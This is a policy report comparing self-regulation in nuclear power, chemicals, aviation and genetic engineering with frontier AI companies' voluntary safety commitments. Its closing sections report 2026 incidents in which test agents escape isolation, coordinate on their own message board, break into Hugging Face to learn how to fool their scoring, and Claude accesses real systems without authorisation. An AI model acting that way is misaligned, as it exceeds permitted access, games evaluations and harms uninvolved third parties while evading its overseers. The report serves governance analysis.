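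Members and non-members are hard to compare because firms choose whether to join. A company whose pollution is unusually hard to reduce might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, and joining makes its Louisiana plant a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey does not itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner, so a change in Louisiana is more likely to be an effect of membership.

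The published study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out about three and a half years of progress. The earlier draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found no effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7–9% in some. The size of the harm is uncertain, but none of these studies found that Responsible Care reduced pollution at the average member's plants.

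The same economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership considerably reduced the likelihood of accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

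The industry eventually strengthened the programme. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on the research, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme required outside verification. Third-party certification of the wider programme followed in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found in preliminary work that certification lowered members' emissions relative to other plants', but another version of their analysis found no significant effect. Members' plants still polluted more than others. Outside inspection seems to have helped less than critics of the original programme might have hoped, perhaps because certifiers mainly check how a company manages pollution rather than how much it emits.

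### Aviation's protected reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. The analysts remove names and other identifying information, add the report to a public database, and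 warn the industry if the danger is urgent. People have filed around two million reports.

Two protections make this possible. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will usually waive the penalty for a person who filed a report within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the person's only one in the past five years. Admitting a mistake promptly is therefore safer than hiding it. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to want other people's mistakes in the database, because they are on board when something goes wrong.

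Airlines compete fiercely, so aviation's reporting system is good evidence that rivals can share safety information. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power, and that similar bodies could help with frontier AI. But the reporting system is only one part of aviation safety, since airlines also need licences and aircraft need government approval.

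Aviation also shows the danger of letting a manufacturer check too much of its own work. The FAA let Boeing employees handle much of the approval of the 737 MAX while the company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for well over a year.

### The pause on genetic engineering

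In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. If an engineered strain turned out to be dangerous and escaped, it might multiply and spread, and nobody could recall it.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other inserted DNA from viruses that infect animals, including some that cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it.

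In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. Laboratories would use physical barriers such as sealed cabinets, and riskier work would also require bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

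Scientists paused their research for some months, used the time to design safeguards, and then resumed it. The fear of an irreversible release seems to have made voluntary restraint easier by giving everyone a reason to stop.

The low financial stakes also helped. Most of the scientists worked at universities, and Berg later said this left them freer to speak openly than researchers with commercial ties would be. A scientist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but not a business worth billions. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many followed them. Critics objected that the scientists had mostly judged their own work and had left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. Because the danger turned out to be small, the absence of a disaster does not prove that the precautions worked.

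### How frontier AI compares

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | Genetic engineering, 1974–76 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Operators can stop a reactor but cannot undo contamination | Companies can stop a leak but cannot undo deaths | Regulators can ground aircraft but cannot undo crashes | Nobody could recall an organism that spread | Developers can withdraw a closed model but not published weights |
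| Harm across borders | Fallout can reach other countries | Mostly local, though air and rivers carry some pollution | Mostly limited to those on board or below | Possible if an organism spread | Likely, since people can use a model from anywhere |
| Number of firms and rivalry | About 26 operators, mostly regional | About 1,500 firms with much competition | Many airlines, few makers of large aircraft, strong competition | Few laboratories, academic rivalry, little money | Few leaders, intense rivalry, others months behind |
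| Ease of inspection | Fixed sites with similar designs | Fixed sites, varied processes, published emissions | Physical aircraft with flight recorders | Visible precautions, scattered laboratories | Visible data centres, opaque models |
| Government backing | Regulator can close a plant | Pollution laws, but no agency enforced the code | Regulator licenses airlines and approves aircraft | Conditions on research grants from 1976 | Limited, and varies by country |

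Nuclear power suggests that self-regulation can work even when harm is irreversible and crosses borders. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, and no company or government could reverse it. Yet the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is widely credited with making American reactors safer, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care program failed to reduce pollution that was mostly more local. INPO's ability to inspect and punish its members, and the weaker competition among them, explain this difference better than the size of the hazard does.

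King and Lenox make much the same comparison, noting that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, that government regulation softened competition among its members, and that the NRC was ready to punish companies that only pretended to comply. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be officials, independent certifiers, journalists or campaigners.

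Two failures support this view. According to the National Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme in 2004. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric companies had resisted federal rules on toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors, which were subject to expert inspection by INPO and a powerful regulator, while oversight of its coal ash was much weaker.

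In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The schemes worked less well when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks or means of enforcement. Mitch and colleagues expect certification run by the AI industry to achieve medium-to-low security, because strict standards would discourage companies from joining. They rate self-regulation without certification even lower.

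The evidence on rivalry is more mixed. In a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), listed reasons why other industries would struggle to copy INPO. He said nuclear operators had been through one transforming accident together, competed little because they served different regions, used nearly identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. Frontier AI companies compete fiercely and have many trade secrets.

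Recent changes in nuclear power give some support to Ellis's explanation. Camacho reports that several start-ups with novel reactor designs are reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some said it was too early to commit, and most had never built a reactor. At the same time, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because it considered the industry's safety culture so strong. But established operators kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors, and airlines share it too. Strong rivalry may be more likely to stop companies from creating such a system than to end one that already works.

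Spillover still matters in these cases, even if the total size of the hazard does not. An emergency shutdown costs the operator money. Responsible Care seems to have done better against accidents, which hurt its members, than against pollution, which mostly hurt others. This matches Trout's distinction between AI accidents that hurt a company's customers and those that hurt third parties.

### Objections to the comparison

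The four industries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power, and reports a similar worry in them that history does not show what would have happened under different rules and that the surviving records may be biased.

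Hatz also collects objections specific to AI, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy INPO, whose inspectors could grade a plant because the industry broadly agreed on what a well-run reactor looked like. AI experts disagree about which risks are serious and how much testing is enough, so an AI inspectorate would have to grade companies against disputed standards.

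Another objection is that AI changes too fast for inspectors to keep up. INPO visited each site every two years, and a frontier model may be obsolete in less than a year. Inspectors based at a company, as METR's staff now are at Anthropic, could keep up better than visiting teams. But INPO benefited from decades of experience with the same machines, while AI inspectors would have to keep learning about new models.

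Some objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology apply more to weapons than to power. Critics point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. That hardly weakens a comparison with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members are mostly private companies. Critics also say that software is harder to detect than uranium. This matters for enforcing a treaty, but less for an industry body whose members have agreed to let inspectors in.

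Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss, and show which approaches are unlikely to transfer. The researchers in the review who studied domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic that AI regulators can adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation.

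Some of the reviewed authors point out that releasing a model's weights has no direct parallel in nuclear technology. INPO and the aviation reporting system both work by finding small failures before they become disasters. A nuclear operator that finds a cracked pipe can shut down the reactor for repairs, and an airline can ground its fleet. An AI company can likewise withdraw a closed model, but not one whose weights it has published.

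## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Judged mainly by what they publish, AI companies have mostly kept promises that were cheap or helped sell their products, but have done much worse on expensive promises that outsiders cannot easily check. Researchers have had to rely on this evidence because, for most of the time since 2023, AI companies had no inspectors like those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, who visited every plant and could tell the institute which members kept their promises.

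### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight promises into 30 smaller ones, such as running a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model's weights. A company earned a point for each smaller promise it had kept by the end of 2024, according to its own public documents. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and promise and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

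The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
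| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find faults ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI on major problems, such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest score is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce images or sound and mostly got the points automatically. The other half still averaged 84%. The paper gives two figures for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. With either figure, protecting weights had the lowest score, and most companies scored zero on it.

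The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more surprising, because a company that pays for such reports has good reason to advertise the offer. Eight companies earned no points.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026. It adds that AI companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid harsher measures, so the threat of regulation may partly explain these agreements.

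### How much the scores prove

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies agreed to publish evidence only in their commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories also developed few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. But for each of the three points on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

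High scores are also easy to overrate. All 30 points count equally and only three concern model weights, so a company could leave its weights unprotected and still score 90%. Wang and colleagues were also lenient where the wording was vague. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

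Some companies judged themselves even more leniently. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but this material was already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not say that it covered its AI systems.

It is also unclear how much the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) made a similar point about the companies' other efforts. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep the commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

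### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese companies: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI). This is the clearest breach of any of the commitments, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

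It is harder to tell whether the other companies have kept their word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it complied.

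Each company also sets its own thresholds. If its model is about to cross one, the company could move the threshold instead of stopping, without clearly breaking the Seoul promise. Revisions to the frameworks are therefore an important part of the record.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon.

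Anthropic kept that promise in May 2025, when it activated the stricter safeguards, including filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them. It also disclosed some small failures. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

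Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025. The standard had previously made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version made exceptions for all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor, but it weakened a promise to protect model weights just as the stricter standard was coming into use.

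Anthropic made much larger changes on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the main ones:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a future level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
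| Models that automate AI research | Extra duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Threshold applies once a model could double the pace of AI progress |
| Reports | Mainly on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans | Few details about future safeguards | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. What it weakened were promises about more capable models.

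Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

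The second reason was that governments had been slow to act. The third was that Anthropic could not meet some of the later requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also feared that if it paused alone, ["the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace"](S22), according to the policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

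The timing of one change looks suspicious. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. Williams and Freund report a more charitable explanation. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. A company may report a danger more honestly if doing so doesn't force it to stop.

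### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause, because it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. The old policy also had a little-noticed exception that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent measures. But Williams and Freund think many people understood the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments.

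Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge a change on its merits instead of presuming it is bad. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy initially if he had expected people to treat revisions as failures. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's decision to revise the policy, since nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. But outsiders also have reason not to rely on such a policy, because the company can withdraw a promise when it becomes burdensome.

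Anthropic has followed through on several parts of the new policy. It published Risk Reports in February and August 2026. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promised to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met its goal in October, almost three months early.

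Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic also chose to delay its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic used the time partly to protect its model weights. OpenAI likewise ended work on GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model showed high levels of deception. These decisions suggest that companies sometimes delay or drop models without having specifically promised to.

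In October Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the rewritten policy among several reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but customers and governments need to know what the company will do next time, when the cost may be higher.

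### Changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its framework to say it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the decision publicly.

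Google mostly added requirements. Its September 2025 revision introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs in high-stakes situations, and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models. Google said it drew on experience with earlier versions and discussions with outside experts.

Promises that depend on rivals' conduct are easier to keep, but they let the least careful company weaken everyone else's safeguards. They can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic's new policy, for example, requires it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

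### The White House Accord

The Trump administration also relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 the president signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and the final order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), officials told companies in August that the government would not publish the framework for these reviews. The public therefore cannot check whether companies follow it.

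The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the White House Accord of 29 September and circulated a draft, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with Trump. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon did not sign, although they attended the lunch where the others agreed to it and both companies had joined the 2023 pledge.

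The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of checks that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
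2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems they identify.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

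National Law Review points out that the arrangement resembles the way banks and other large companies check their own risk management. But the Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It does not define what counts as an independent auditor, and companies can keep the auditors' reports secret. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, but nothing in its four layers lets one company inspect or punish another.

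Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, suit each signatory's business and let the public check compliance. The Accord does poorly on all three. It does not define "robust" controls, it holds Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, to the same terms as OpenAI, and it does not require companies to publish evidence. None of its four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft, the 2023 promise on which companies scored worst.

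The outside auditor is the most promising part of the Accord. Sanger (2026), who compared the Accord with the 2023 pledge, considers outside scrutiny of companies' development work an advance. An auditor who examines a company's controls may find faults that tests of a finished model would miss. But it is unclear how much the Accord adds, because some signatories had already taken or promised some of these steps (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

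### The first deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
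| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These commitments are easier to check than the Accord. By January, journalists should be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and its plan. But the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), and the timetable sets no date for auditors to finish. The minimum standards are also internal, so a company could meet the deadline with very weak ones.

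Anthropic and OpenAI should find it easy to hire an auditor, since both already had outside evaluators working inside them. Acting on an audit will be harder when the auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a profitable release. In that case, the Accord requires the board committee to make sure somebody fixes the problem, but does not specify what else it must do.

### Can consumer-protection law enforce a pledge?

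The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Accord may be more enforceable than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company publicly promised independent audits and did not carry them out, the FTC might be able to punish it. Companies could then choose their own methods and auditors, and the government could still act against those that broke their promises.

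This approach would work best for simple factual claims. The FTC could establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to prove that the company's controls were not robust. It would also have a weak case against a company that openly withdrew a promise, as Anthropic did in February, because customers would know about the change. If companies expect the FTC to hold them to their pledges, their lawyers have a reason to make future pledges vaguer.

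Cato also points out that the Accord does not settle who decides whether controls are adequate, what penalties are possible, or what happens if a new developer refuses to join. Cato worries that without clear limits, the executive branch could punish companies with little justification. This libertarian objection also matters to people who want strict enforcement, because an administration with that much discretion could choose to do nothing.

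Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its authors already knew voluntary promises would not be enough, so President Biden followed it with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Buchanan thinks AI's progress since then has made the need for government action clearer. He is not hostile to the industry, having consulted for Anthropic and other companies.

The 2023 pledge supports Buchanan's account, because the companies presented their promises as temporary measures until regulation arrived. Cato may still be right that the FTC could punish a company for lying about its safeguards. But the FTC could not make Microsoft or Amazon sign the Accord, or use it to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that the company had never promised to withhold.

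### Which failures do the four features explain?

Many of the failures can be explained without anything specific to AI. Nothing about AI prevents a company from publishing a safety framework or paying outsiders to report flaws. Companies that neglected these promises probably did so because the work took time and brought in no money, which could happen in any industry.

The opacity of AI models explains part of Anthropic's retreat. A promise to act when a model crosses a threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when it has. Anthropic's tests could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold, and another company that made the same promise in good faith would probably have had the same problem.

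Competition explains more of the decision to drop the pause, as the race model predicts. Competition is an ordinary commercial pressure, but spillover makes it more harmful.

The low scores on weight security are harder to interpret, because they may reflect secrecy more than neglect. A company has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, which are among its most valuable property, although spillover leaves it with too little reason to pay for full protection. Irreversibility makes poor protection much more serious but does not explain it.

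Concentration explains the least, since the largest developers have the best record. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% when scored on the 2023 pledge, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Concentration may affect what companies promise more than whether they keep their promises. Zuckerberg, the main author of the Accord, runs one of the six companies it is supposed to restrain.

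## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

Published promises are weak evidence of how a company will cope when a model does something nobody intended. Three episodes from 2026 are better evidence: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude took unintended actions on real websites, and Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

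In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which use a computer and work for long periods without a person directing each step. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got past both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers, and copied private code and data. Nobody told them to do this, whereas human criminals were behind the AI-assisted attacks of that autumn. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

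METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not give the number in its own report, but it confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

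OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. METR inferred instead that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they had already found a way to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

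Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused to take part, including one that called it "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in the hours before the attack joined in. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. The people in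 charge of the response had not understood why the message board mattered.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It connected them with the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

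The models' opacity does not explain this delay very well. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not applied them to this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made with hindsight, but if they are roughly right, the company had useful safeguards and failed to use them where the models were most dangerous.

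Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test, had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. Safeguards on leading closed models blocked its analysis of the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI bore some of the consequences too, since it shut down the research model and paused some of its training.

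Most of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. People download models from the site billions of times a year, so a malicious change could have spread widely. OpenAI could also stop its agents and restrict access to the weights of the model behind most of the attack.

### Who investigated, and on whose terms

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of what individual agents had done and written. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to examine. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published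 report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its findings. Concentration matters here because an investigator who offends one of a handful of companies may lose access to a large part of the field.

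The investigation was still valuable. Without it, the public might not have learned how many agents took part, and would have had a less accurate idea of why they did it.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

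Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The case tests, at the state level, the Cato Institute's idea that laws against deception can hold AI companies to their safety claims. The fines alone may not deter OpenAI much. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models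 would probably matter more.

The lawsuit could also make companies less open, because Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI itself reported. A company that expects its disclosures to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to look less hard for failures and write less down. A scheme that protects reports as aviation's does, with the same exceptions for accidents and crimes, might cover most of the 80 incidents but not the attack on Hugging Face.

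### Claude on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to examine its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic announced the findings on 30 July.

The search had missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the incidents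 for an initial eight weeks, much longer than METR had spent at OpenAI.

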